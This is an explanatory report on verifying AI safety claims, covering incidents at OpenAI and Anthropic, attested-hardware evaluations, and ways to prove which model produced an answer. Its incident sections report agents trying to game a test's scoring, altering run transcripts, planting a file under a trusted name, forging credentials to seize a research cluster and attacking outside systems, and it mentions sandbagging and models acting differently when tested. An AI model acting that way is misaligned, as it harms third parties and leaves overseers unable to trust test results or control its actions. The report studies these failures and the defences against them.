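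A nonprofit estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images on X in 11 days. The nonprofit did not assess consent, so its estimate does not show how many of the images match those described in the lawsuits. The states would still have to prove what the companies promised as well as what Grok did.

Virginia alleges only misrepresentation and concealment, so its case will test fairly directly whether a court treats a false assurance about an AI model's safety like any other false advertising. Oregon also objects to the product's design. If the states prove their case, the developer made the false statements itself, without going through an evaluator.

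### OpenAI: agents that interfered with their own test

A test result can also be unreliable because the test itself went wrong. ExploitGym measures whether an AI agent, a model that can run programs and carry out multi-step tasks, can break into software. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving hidden data called a flag. In July 2026, OpenAI ran the test on several models, mainly an internal one that it did not plan to release. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet.

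OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model before these runs. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

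In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI said the models had looked for secret information that would let them cheat. METR examined the agents' written reasoning and concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, rather than steal answers. The agents had already found a way to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, but acted on the assumption that the scorer would also read the record of each run and reject any flag obtained improperly.

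METR understands that OpenAI's scorer did no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting a calculated flag. OpenAI confirms that the attack did not improve the score. For an attestation, the missing check matters more than the attack, because without it, a pass did not prove the ability being tested. Anyone who signed a score from these runs in good faith could have signed a false attestation. In a test of hacking, the error would make a model look more dangerous than the evidence warranted, while a similar weakness in a test of good behaviour would make it look safer.

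Some agents also altered the evidence an evaluator would use to find such errors. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained commands that differed from those the agent had run, though only on a small scale. DigiNotar had the same problem when it kept its logs on servers the intruder controlled.

OpenAI also found that agents had tried to replace a trusted part of a test environment by storing their own file under its name. A test computer that requested the part by name could have received the agents' file, which would have let an agent complete its task. OpenAI found no evidence that any computer had run the file. A system that checked the part's hash as well as its name would have rejected the file.

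OpenAI reports that on 19 July agents found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left in shared storage, used it to forge administrator credentials, and gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Like the tokens in the Microsoft case, the credentials were forged with a stolen key, but they gave access to computers and did not vouch for a test result. A security alert that day led OpenAI to stop the test. An internal team had seen the message board in late May, and on 27 June staff who investigated another alert advised that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

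OpenAI limited the investigation to events up to 13 July, so METR could not check the events of 19 July. The public account of how agents took over the research cluster therefore comes from OpenAI alone. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also noted the investigation's narrow period.

METR discloses its other constraints. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. METR also acknowledges that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced its drafting. It stands by its findings, which were unflattering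 to OpenAI.

On 3 August the UK's AI Security Institute told OpenAI that in some cases models from OpenAI and another company had gone beyond the permitted scope of a hacking test the institute was running.

### Anthropic: a prompt that was wrong about the test

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The test environment, run by the outside evaluation company Irregular, was misconfigured and connected to the internet, although the prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access.

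Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the intrusions, and neither had the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach. Anthropic attributed the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Irregular told Axios that it was still conducting its own investigation (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

If Anthropic or Irregular had certified that these tests ran in isolation, the statement would have been false, even though both believed it was true. A score would also have been hard to interpret, because in four runs the model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and was no longer doing the exercise the evaluators had designed.

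Anthropic's first report missed an incident from January 2026. The company had used an AI-assisted search to select the runs to examine, and the search missed some that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed these runs in August while collecting records for METR, and found the incident, the fourth overall, among them. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is somewhat reassuring, but Claude was reviewing records of its own and related models' behaviour, and the first AI-assisted search had already missed relevant runs.

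Anthropic also withdrew its original explanation. In July it had said that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, and that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. After more analysis, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real. When researchers reran parts of one incident with clearer signs that the environment was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

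Anthropic's safety checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. They had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. The earlier results may have been accurate for the tests Anthropic ran, but the incidents made them outdated as evidence of how the models would behave.

Anthropic has since added such an exercise. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. In every case the newer models first stated that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the result to the real world. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and nobody can tell from a signature on the result whether that happened.

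### What exposed each case

Statistical analysis by outsiders revealed the private tests on Chatbot Arena. Signing the scores would not have helped, because they were real. A public log could have helped if the site had required companies to enter every version before voting began. Anyone could then have seen that a published score came from the best of 27 versions. If companies could wait for the results before making entries, they could leave out the versions that scored badly. In Certificate Transparency, a CA similarly obtains its timestamps before it issues the final certificate.

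The Delve reports came to light through a leak. Digital signatures would have confirmed only that the audit firms had issued them. A public log of hashes would not have revealed the most suspicious feature, the near-identical text, because two reports that differ only in the client's name have completely different hashes. The log could still have shown how many reports each firm signed and when. If two firms had registered hundreds of audits in six months, a customer could have asked how many people they employed. Outsiders would have needed the reports themselves to compare the texts, and suppliers usually share those only with customers.

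Grok's images on X were public, so people could compare the product's behaviour with the companies' promises. Few safety claims are that easy to check. Claims about hacking or weapons, for instance, usually concern answers that neither the developer nor the evaluator wants to publish.

The failures at OpenAI and Anthropic were discovered through security alerts and reviews of private logs. Signing the test results would have produced valid signatures without making the results more reliable. OpenAI would have benefited from keeping the record of each run where the agents could not change it, and from regularly adding hashes of the record to an outside log so that later alterations could be detected. Anthropic's records were already good enough to reveal the intrusions, but nobody had looked for them. The earliest incident went unnoticed for about seven months, much as Fina's certificates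 for 1.1.1.1 went unnoticed in public logs for a year and a half. Anyone could read those logs, but METR could read the companies' transcripts only because OpenAI and Anthropic allowed it.

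## Training and evaluating models inside attested hardware, 2024–2026

Developers and evaluators have secrets to protect from each other. If Birch gives Alder the model's weights, somebody at Alder could leak them, and competitors could use a model that Birch spent heavily to train. If Alder instead sends its prompts to Birch's servers, Birch can read them and train the next version to refuse those requests. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer could also train a model to underperform on a test it knows, which would hide dangerous abilities.

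Test questions can also end up in training data by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models.

A clean room is meant to protect both sides. Birch and Alder each check the signed report of the software inside a TEE, then Birch loads its weights and Alder loads its prompts. The software runs the test, releases only the result and deletes the rest. *TRUCE* (2024), an early proposal for private tests, compares TEEs with handing everything to a third party that both sides trust. But that party would have to hold the weights, and Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's unprotected weights to keep a test secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods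 protect the evaluator's secrets particularly badly.

### AICert: tying a model to its training

In July 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, and the start-up Mithril Security released AICert, which uses attested hardware to produce a signed record of how a model was trained. It relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records hashes of the software a computer loads. AICert adds hashes of the training code, the training data and the finished weights, and the TPM signs them together. Anyone with the data can hash it and check that it matches the record.

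Millet goes too far in *AICert v1.0* by claiming that companies can use the tool to prove that they did not train on copyrighted or biased data. The hashes identify the data, but someone still has to read it to find out whether any is copyrighted. The prototype also covers only fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, so the record omits the model's earlier training. In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, Aguirre and Millet (2024) acknowledge that AICert worked only with public data on Microsoft's Azure cloud, that no third party had audited it, and that it did not yet address poisoned data.

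*AIBoMGen* (2026) produces a similar record without a TEE. Its platform trains the model and does not let customers run their own code, which they could use to falsify the record. This is simpler, but relying parties have to trust whoever runs the platform.

### Attestable Audits: three signed steps

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Cambridge, sets out a complete protocol for safety tests. In each step, a TEE starts from a published program, generates a key pair and includes the public key in its attestation report. Birch and Alder check the report and encrypt their files so that only this TEE can read them.

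1. **Preparation.** If the full model *M* is too big for the TEE that will run the test, Birch uploads it to a TEE that makes a compressed version, *Mq*. The TEE signs the hashes of both.
2. **Audit.** Birch uploads *Mq*, and Alder uploads its prompts and grading software, which it has agreed with the regulator. The TEE runs the test and releases a single overall result, *R*. It signs a statement that links *R* to the hashes of the model and the test.
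3. **Use.** Birch loads *M* into a TEE that serves customers. This TEE fetches the earlier attestations and shuts down if the model's hash does not match them. It then signs each answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and *R*.

In simplified form, the three attestations are:

*A1* = Sign(chip's private key, software ‖ H(*M*) ‖ H(*Mq*))

*A2* = Sign(chip's private key, software ‖ H(*Mq*) ‖ H(test) ‖ *R*)

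*A3* = Sign(chip's private key, software ‖ H(*M*) ‖ prompt ‖ answer ‖ *R*)

The first two go into a transparency log. The hospital can start from an answer and use *A3* to identify the model, *A1* to find its compressed version, and *A2* to find that version's score, without seeing the weights or the prompts. It can also tell whether two models were given the same secret test by comparing the test hashes.

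The paper's pseudocode omits *R* from the data that the TEE signs in the second step, although according to the text the attestation covers it. This is presumably a slip, but a system built from the pseudocode would leave the score unprotected.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. These could not use a graphics processor, so the researchers chose a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and rounded its weights to 4 bits each. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which tested exam knowledge, summaries of news articles and toxic answers. For comparison, they ran the same compressed model on ordinary processors without an enclave, and a 16-bit version on a graphics processor. Speed is in tokens, which are words or parts of words:

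| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| No enclave, graphics processor | 202 | $0.12 |

The paper's introduction and conclusion give the cost as 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but that figure is for the processor without an enclave ($2.61 against $0.12). With the enclave, the cost is $5.80, or about 48 times that of the graphics processor. The enclave roughly doubles the cost, and the rest of the difference comes from not using a graphics processor.

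A 48-fold increase in cost can still be affordable when the original cost is small. If each of Alder's 1,000 prompts drew a 200-token answer, the prototype would take about 30 hours and cost $12, compared with 17 minutes and 24 cents on the graphics processor. Memory was the bigger obstacle because leading models are far too large for these enclaves.

Newer graphics processors have a protected mode. Schnabl and colleagues expected that these processors could reduce the overhead to about five times, but later measurements found much less. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) tested Nvidia's two latest generations. With software adapted to the protected mode, the delay between tokens grew by as little as 1%. With unadapted software, it grew by about 30% on a busy machine and more than doubled on a quiet one. Training slowed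 by 18% to 32%.

The chip calculates at full speed in protected mode, but data and commands passing between it and the main processor are encrypted and take a less direct route. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which sells this kind of computing, and most of their figures come from single runs. Still, a vendor has little reason to exaggerate the slowdown, and even a doubling would hardly matter for an occasional safety test.

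### Whether a result for a compressed model carries over

The preparation step in *Attestable Audits* proves that the compressed model *Mq* came from the original model *M*, but not that the two behave alike. To check whether they do, Schnabl and colleagues compressed Llama to 2, 4 and 8 bits per weight and repeated the tests outside the enclave. The three versions gave 10, 12 and 11 toxic answers, respectively, to 500 prompts, and the paper suggests that compression may have little effect on toxicity.

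The sample is too small to support much confidence. A rate of 2.4% measured on 500 prompts has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the evaluation could easily have missed a rise from 2% to 3.5%. Only 1.78% of the prompts in the toxicity benchmark are jailbreaks, which are deliberate attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A sample of 500 would include about nine of them, though a safety evaluator would care about these prompts most.

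The difference was larger on exam questions. The compressed model in the enclave answered 51.4% correctly, while the 16-bit model on the graphics processor answered 58.9%. Some of the gap came from answers the software could not parse, and the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could process at once. But if the questions had tested dangerous knowledge, testing the compressed version would have made the product look safer than it was.

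A result for the compressed model is therefore reasonable evidence about the original only if someone has compared the two on the same kind of test, with enough prompts. Birch could avoid this by selling the version that Alder tested. Protected graphics processors also make the problem less common, since a model that fits on them doesn't need to be compressed.

### A rehearsal with public material, 2024

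*Attestable Audits* involved no real developer or evaluator with secrets to protect. In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) had already rehearsed a confidential evaluation with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of one of its own, and the institute supplied five rows from a public set of biology questions. The test ran on a protected Nvidia H100 graphics processor in Microsoft's cloud.

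The participants worked with OpenMined's software, PySyft. A researcher wrote the test using dummy versions of the model and questions, then submitted the code to both organisations. It could run only after both had approved it. With everyone on one call, the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took just 71 seconds of that. (A separate account, *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), says only that the run took "under two hours".)

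The two sides spent most of the time agreeing on what to run, so faster chips would not have helped much. They would presumably have needed longer if real secrets had been involved. The researcher could also see the model's design during the rehearsal, which a company would not normally accept for its own products.

### Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 2026

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first tests in which both sides had real secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, call them "double-blind" because the evaluator cannot see the weights and Google cannot see the prompts. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and there were two evaluators:

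- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry consortium MLCommons. They came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm.
- Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

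According to the joint technical report, *Double Blind Evals*, the tests ran on one 80 GB H100 attached to a server with Intel's TDX in Google's cloud. As in 2024, PySyft held the files and ran only what both sides had approved.

Google did not want to reveal all the software that runs Gemini, but an evaluator had to be sure that the software would not copy the prompts out of the enclave. PySyft therefore lets each side hide parts of its code, as long as those parts use only functions from an approved list. The list could include a function that adds two tables of numbers, but not one that starts a server. The evaluator can then be confident, without reading the hidden code, that it can't send anything out.

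Google could not fully meet this condition. Trask, Messing and colleagues explain that removing Google's proprietary routines from Gemini's software would have taken too much engineering, so some code was neither inspected nor on the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this gap. Trask and colleagues disclose two more weaknesses. Outsiders cannot rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that its hash matches the public source code, because each build uses a private signing key, and Google's own services sign and verify the attestation report.

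These limits meant the evaluators had to trust Google's hidden routines and its verification service to some extent. Google's announcement and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* therefore go too far in stating without qualification that Google could not see the prompts. The arrangement was still better than sending the prompts to Google in readable form.

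Google also owned the servers. The technical report says that a cloud provider could not recover an enclave's data even by physically inspecting the memory, but researchers had extracted keys from up-to-date TDX servers that way a year earlier. Google is very unlikely to open up its own machines to read a set of test prompts, but the design was supposed to spare evaluators from making that judgment. The 2024 rehearsal was better in this respect because it used Microsoft's cloud, though a developer may refuse to send valuable weights to another company's servers.

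Trask, Messing and colleagues publish no scores, number of prompts or running times, so a customer learns nothing from their report about how safe the model is. The report also gives two version numbers for the benchmark's hazard standard, 1.0 and 1.4. A published hash of the test would clear up this kind of confusion. AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and judged them. An attestation of such a run could show which answers the model gave, but customers would still have to trust AVERI for the final score.

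The report also speculates that enclaves could help in tests of hacking ability, because a model that altered its weights or its test environment would change the enclave's hash and stop the run. That would be useful after the events at OpenAI, but ordinary attestation covers only what a server loads at the start, so it would miss such a change.

### Looking inside a model, 2026

Some evaluators want to study a model's internal calculations as well as its answers, because a model may have abilities it does not show when asked, or retain dangerous knowledge that its developer tried to remove. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* argues that testing answers alone cannot reliably detect such problems, and that developers refuse deeper access because it could expose trade secrets.

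Pour Demain, a policy think tank in Brussels, has designed a clean room in which an auditor could record the values that pass between a model's layers, or change them to see how the answers change, without receiving the weights. The design builds on *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025). Pour Demain tried it on Tinfoil's platform with GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, spread over eight H200 graphics processors. The trial used vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute.

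In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report that the protected mode increased running time by 33% to 38%. Their breakdown gives 33.4% for GLM-5.1, so the higher figure apparently comes from another model. Without the auditing tool, protection slowed GLM-5.1 by only 6.7%. The tool itself adds little overhead, but it prevents the graphics processor from saving time by replaying a recorded series of instructions, so the main processor has to send each one separately over the encrypted link.

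Speed was therefore not a serious obstacle even for a model almost a hundred times the size of the one in *Attestable Audits*. Deciding how much an auditor may take away is harder. The internal values can reveal something about the weights, so Pour Demain's design restricts and monitors what leaves the enclave. Limits that are too strict may cause the auditor to miss what it is looking for, but the developer may not agree to the audit if they are too loose. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes the underlying hardware as ready for use, but says the layer that would give auditors this controlled access still has to be built and tested.

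Developers are not obliged to offer such access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use. Clean rooms remove one good reason to refuse access, because an audit no longer requires the developer to hand over the weights.

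### What an attested run proves

Suppose Birch and Alder complete all of this, and the hospital receives an attestation that the model with hash *h* scored 2% on the test with hash *t*. If the hardware is sound, Alder cannot have altered the score, and Birch cannot have supplied a file other than the one named. Bicakci (2026), who proposes a similar system for research grants in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, rightly says that attestation can show that the declared model processed the declared input, but not that the resulting evaluation is fair or correct. Even this narrower claim depends on the surrounding system. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, warns that confidential computing is not enough on its own to secure an entire system.

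The test itself may also be poor. MLCommons cautions that a good result on AILuminate does not mean a model is safe, only that the benchmark found no critical weaknesses. The prompts differ from what real users type because experts wrote them to be clear-cut, and the scores vary considerably with the choice of prompts and errors in automatic grading. Running the test in an enclave would reproduce all these faults. Secrecy makes them harder to find, because outside researchers cannot criticise prompts they have never seen. A regulator could deal with this by appointing reviewers to read the test in confidence and sign a statement about its hash.

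Secret prompts make it harder to train a model for a particular test, but they do not stop the model from recognising a test. An attestation also does not show how many other runs there were. In the Gemini design, whoever rents the enclave can switch it off at any time. As with the private versions on Chatbot Arena, a public log would help only if it recorded every run before anyone knew the result.

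A dishonest provider can also still substitute a different model when serving customers, as Aguirre and Millet noted in 2024. The third step of *Attestable Audits* addresses this only if Birch serves its customers from TEEs. The Gemini pilots had no such step, and their design shuts down the enclave after the test.

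## Proving which model produced an answer, 2024–2026

Suppose Alder's 2% figure is accurate and an enclave has signed it. A hospital that uses Birch's model over the internet could still be getting answers from a cheaper model, and unlike users of Llama 4, it has no file to hash. Birch may not be responsible, since Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a routing service could secretly swap models to save money, or an attacker could tamper with the output.

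### Comparing answers

An auditor can send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then test whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count the positions at which two answers to a prompt have the same token. They combine three averages of this count:

distance = (two reference answers) + (two service answers) − 2 × (one of each)

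If the same model wrote everything, the three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. Suppose two reference answers share ten tokens on average, two service answers also share ten, but a mixed pair shares only eight. The distance is 10 + 10 − (2 × 8) = 4. To check whether chance could explain a distance of 4, the software can shuffle all the answers into two random groups and recalculate the distance, say 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 4 or more, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

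In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten short answers to each, the test caught a median of 77.4% of altered models. The alterations included quantization (rounding the weights to save memory) and adding a watermark. The test was much worse at detecting mild rounding to 16 bits.

Gao and colleagues then tried the test on 31 services from nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven services gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and some were further off than a completely different model would have been.

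A company can fail the test without cheating, since a wrongly applied setting also changes the answers. Passing also proves little. Together AI disclosed that it quantized models, yet passed every test. (The paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company.) *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test on unofficial resellers and found several mismatches, but cautions that a pass "should not be interpreted as certifying faithful serving".

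### What the comparisons miss

A dishonest provider can evade the test by using a quantized model for only some answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that when 20% of answers came from a quantized model, the test flagged the provider no more often than it would an honest one. Even when all the answers came from the quantized model, the test caught quantization less than 20% of the time on smaller models. The paper's prompts and settings were close to those of Gao and colleagues, so the 77.4% median is a poor guide to how well the test works on any particular model.

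Birch could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Asking the model for its name doesn't help much, because a hidden instruction can make it give another model's name.

Log probabilities, the model's own scores for possible next tokens, give a stronger signal. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) request one token at a time and average its score. This detects a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. The method shows whether a service has changed since the last check, but it doesn't identify the original model. Providers can also withhold the scores, and in March 2025 Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock service offered none.

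Two newer methods try to distinguish model swaps from innocent changes. *KBF* (2026) tests how well a service recalls facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. It caught all 155 substitutions it was looking for and raised no false alarms on 16 genuine services, though a sample that small is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 17%. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses partial substitution, which makes a few answers odd. A different default system prompt or temperature (how random the answers are) tends to shift all the answers, so the method corrects for that general shift and counts the odd answers that remain.

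Anyone can produce the reference answers these comparisons need for an open model, but only Birch can produce them for its secret model. The hospital could therefore use Birch's service to check a reseller, but not to check Birch itself. Alder could help by collecting extra answers during its attested test and later sending the same prompts to Birch's public service under another name. It would need new prompts each time, because Birch can read any that reach its service. This method takes few resources and doesn't need Birch's cooperation after the test. It would probably catch a crude model swap, but not a careful one.

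### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, Birch could show that particular weights produced an answer without revealing them:

1. **Commit.** Birch publishes *C*, a short value calculated from its weights *W*. As with a hash, nobody knows a practical way to find other weights that fit *C*.
2. **Run.** The hospital sends a prompt *x*, and Birch calculates the answer *y* = F(*W*, *x*, *r*). The seed *r* determines the software's random choices.
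3. **Prove.** Birch's software produces a proof *π* that weights matching *C* give this answer.
4. **Verify.** The hospital runs a check that does not need the weights:

Verify(*C*, *x*, *r*, *y*, *π*) = valid or invalid

The hospital can check the proof without repeating the calculation because the software encodes every step as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. If the hospital compares them at one random point out of 2^124, and *d* is about a million (2^20), the chance of missing a wrong calculation is at most 2^20 / 2^124 = 1 in 2^104. In practice the software derives the random point from a hash of the proof so far, so Birch can't choose one where the polynomials happen to agree.

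*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) combines such proofs of a model's outputs on a test dataset into an attestation that a model with fixed, private weights achieved a stated score. If Alder's result named *C*, and Birch later proved its answers to the hospital against the same *C*, the hospital could detect whether the model had been swapped. However, the method used public test inputs, so a developer could train its model on them.

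### How fast the proofs have become

The obstacle has been the time it takes to make a proof. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reviews earlier systems and reports that zkLLM (2024) took under 15 minutes per answer for models with up to 13 billion parameters, while zkGPT (2025) took about 22 seconds for the small model GPT-2. Proving times vary a lot with the set-up. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proofs for three sizes of GPT-2 took between 104 and 526 seconds for just 16 tokens on ordinary processors.

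Two much faster systems appeared in November 2026. Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). Solberg built Sable at MoonMath.ai.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active per token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
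| Speed on one graphics processor | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second |
| Proof size | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Work compared with running the model | About 72 times, or 94 at the heaviest load | 41 to 50 times |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The last comparison of work is rough because FlashProve's baseline was a fast commercial-style set-up, while Sable's was Solberg's own software. Sable suits only open models because, by Solberg's calculation, about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal a secret model's weights.

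FlashProve is fast, but according to Solberg, each proof by default covers only one token, the most likely one to follow a given text. An optional setting checks a whole reply, but by a looser standard. Neither setting checks random sampling, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, acknowledges that FlashProve produces smaller proofs and handles a much larger model.

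Both systems also replace the model with a version that calculates in whole numbers, because the proofs need exact arithmetic. The most likely token in FlashProve's version differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. A single different token can change everything after it, so a proof about the whole-number version provides little evidence about an answer from the ordinary version. Birch would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to its customers.

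Anthropic's team proved the protocol sound in the proof assistant Lean, but does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. No formal proof covers the prover's own code.

The extra computing is acceptable for a safety test. At FlashProve's speed, 1,000 windows of 1,024 tokens would take about two and a half hours on one graphics processor, and checking the proofs would take under five. A 72-fold increase in computing is far too much for every answer Birch sells, but the hospital could ask for proofs of a few answers, chosen at random after it has received them. If Birch had swapped 20% of the answers, 20 such checks would have about a 1% chance (0.8^20) of missing every swap. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add roughly 7% to Birch's computing.

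*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) is designed to avoid the whole-number version. It records the ordinary calculation and proves that random parts of it are correct within a margin for rounding. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. The design also took 450 seconds to prove an answer from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, so it is far from practical for a leading model.

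### Running the prompt again

A verifier with the model's weights can regenerate a sample of Birch's answers, which takes about as much computation as producing them did. But rerunning the same model often gives a different answer. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services with random sampling switched off, and no service's answers exactly matched those of a local copy of the model.

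*LLM-42* (2026) attributes the problem to rounding. If a computer keeps only three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Graphics processors keep more digits, but they still round, and the order in which they add numbers depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests they are handling. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

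Providers can make the calculation repeatable. *EigenAI* (2026) reports 10,000 runs on two H100 servers whose results matched exactly. An older A100 gave scores that differed by about one ten-millionth, so the verifier needs the same kind of chip. *CoRun* (2026) obtained identical answers whether a prompt ran alone or alongside 31 others, though the test limited answers to eight tokens.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues designed a check that tolerates small differences in the probabilities that different chips calculate for the same model. They wanted to stop thieves from smuggling a model's weights out of a data centre inside ordinary-looking answers, but the check should also detect answers from a different model. The verifier needs to know the seed, which determines the random numbers used to choose the model's words. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%, so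 the software picks "yes" for any random number below 0.6. If the seed produces 0.35, the software picks "yes", and it would still do so on a chip that calculated 59.9%. The choice would change only if the random number fell between 0.599 and 0.6, which happens once in 1,000 times.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) scores each token by the probability that honest variation would produce it with the given seed. Usually only one token is plausible, and at most three are. Even when asked to add another number to a list of 99 random numbers, Llama 3.3 70B produced only two different numbers in ten runs.

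One unlikely token is still weak evidence of a substituted model. If rounding differences alone produced one in every 10,000 tokens, about 10% of 1,000-token answers from the original model would contain at least one. A different model that failed to match the original on 5% of tokens would produce about 50 in an answer of that length, so the verifier should look at the rate of unlikely tokens. A lightly quantized version of the original would be harder to distinguish from it.

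*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting on verifying AI development, reports that Rinberg had a prototype by May 2026 and describes it as overcoming the problem of varying outputs. The hospital could not use such a method itself, because the verifier needs the weights, the seed and any hidden prompt. Alder or a regulator might get access to them, perhaps inside an enclave. The hospital should supply its own copies of the answers, since Birch could otherwise submit only genuine ones. Birch must not choose the seed, because it could search for one that makes a substitute model's answer look plausible.

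### Signed answers and published hashes

Birch could also simply sign each answer together with the hash of the weights:

*s* = Sign(Birch's private key, H(*W*) ‖ prompt ‖ answer)

This costs almost nothing, but the hospital has to trust Birch to report the correct hash. Song dismisses such a receipt as "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". Song is right that the hospital can't detect cheating this way, but a signed receipt would still help it in court if a leak later showed that Birch had used another model.

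Anthropic has gone furthest in public towards checking its own outputs. In April 2026 it committed to building a prototype of "provable inference" by 30 September, according to its *Previous goals*. It wanted signatures that tied outputs to specific weights, mainly in case sophisticated attackers modified its models after training.

On 19 October Anthropic said it had broadly achieved this. Its prototype runs on the systems that serve its models and checks that the outputs come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic also signs all its internal token traffic, which has exposed one rare and harmless fault. The company now calls the project "inference verification" because it thinks there are several ways to provide the same assurance. Two weeks after the announcement, it released FlashProve as "intermediate progress" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which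 AI model really answered you*).

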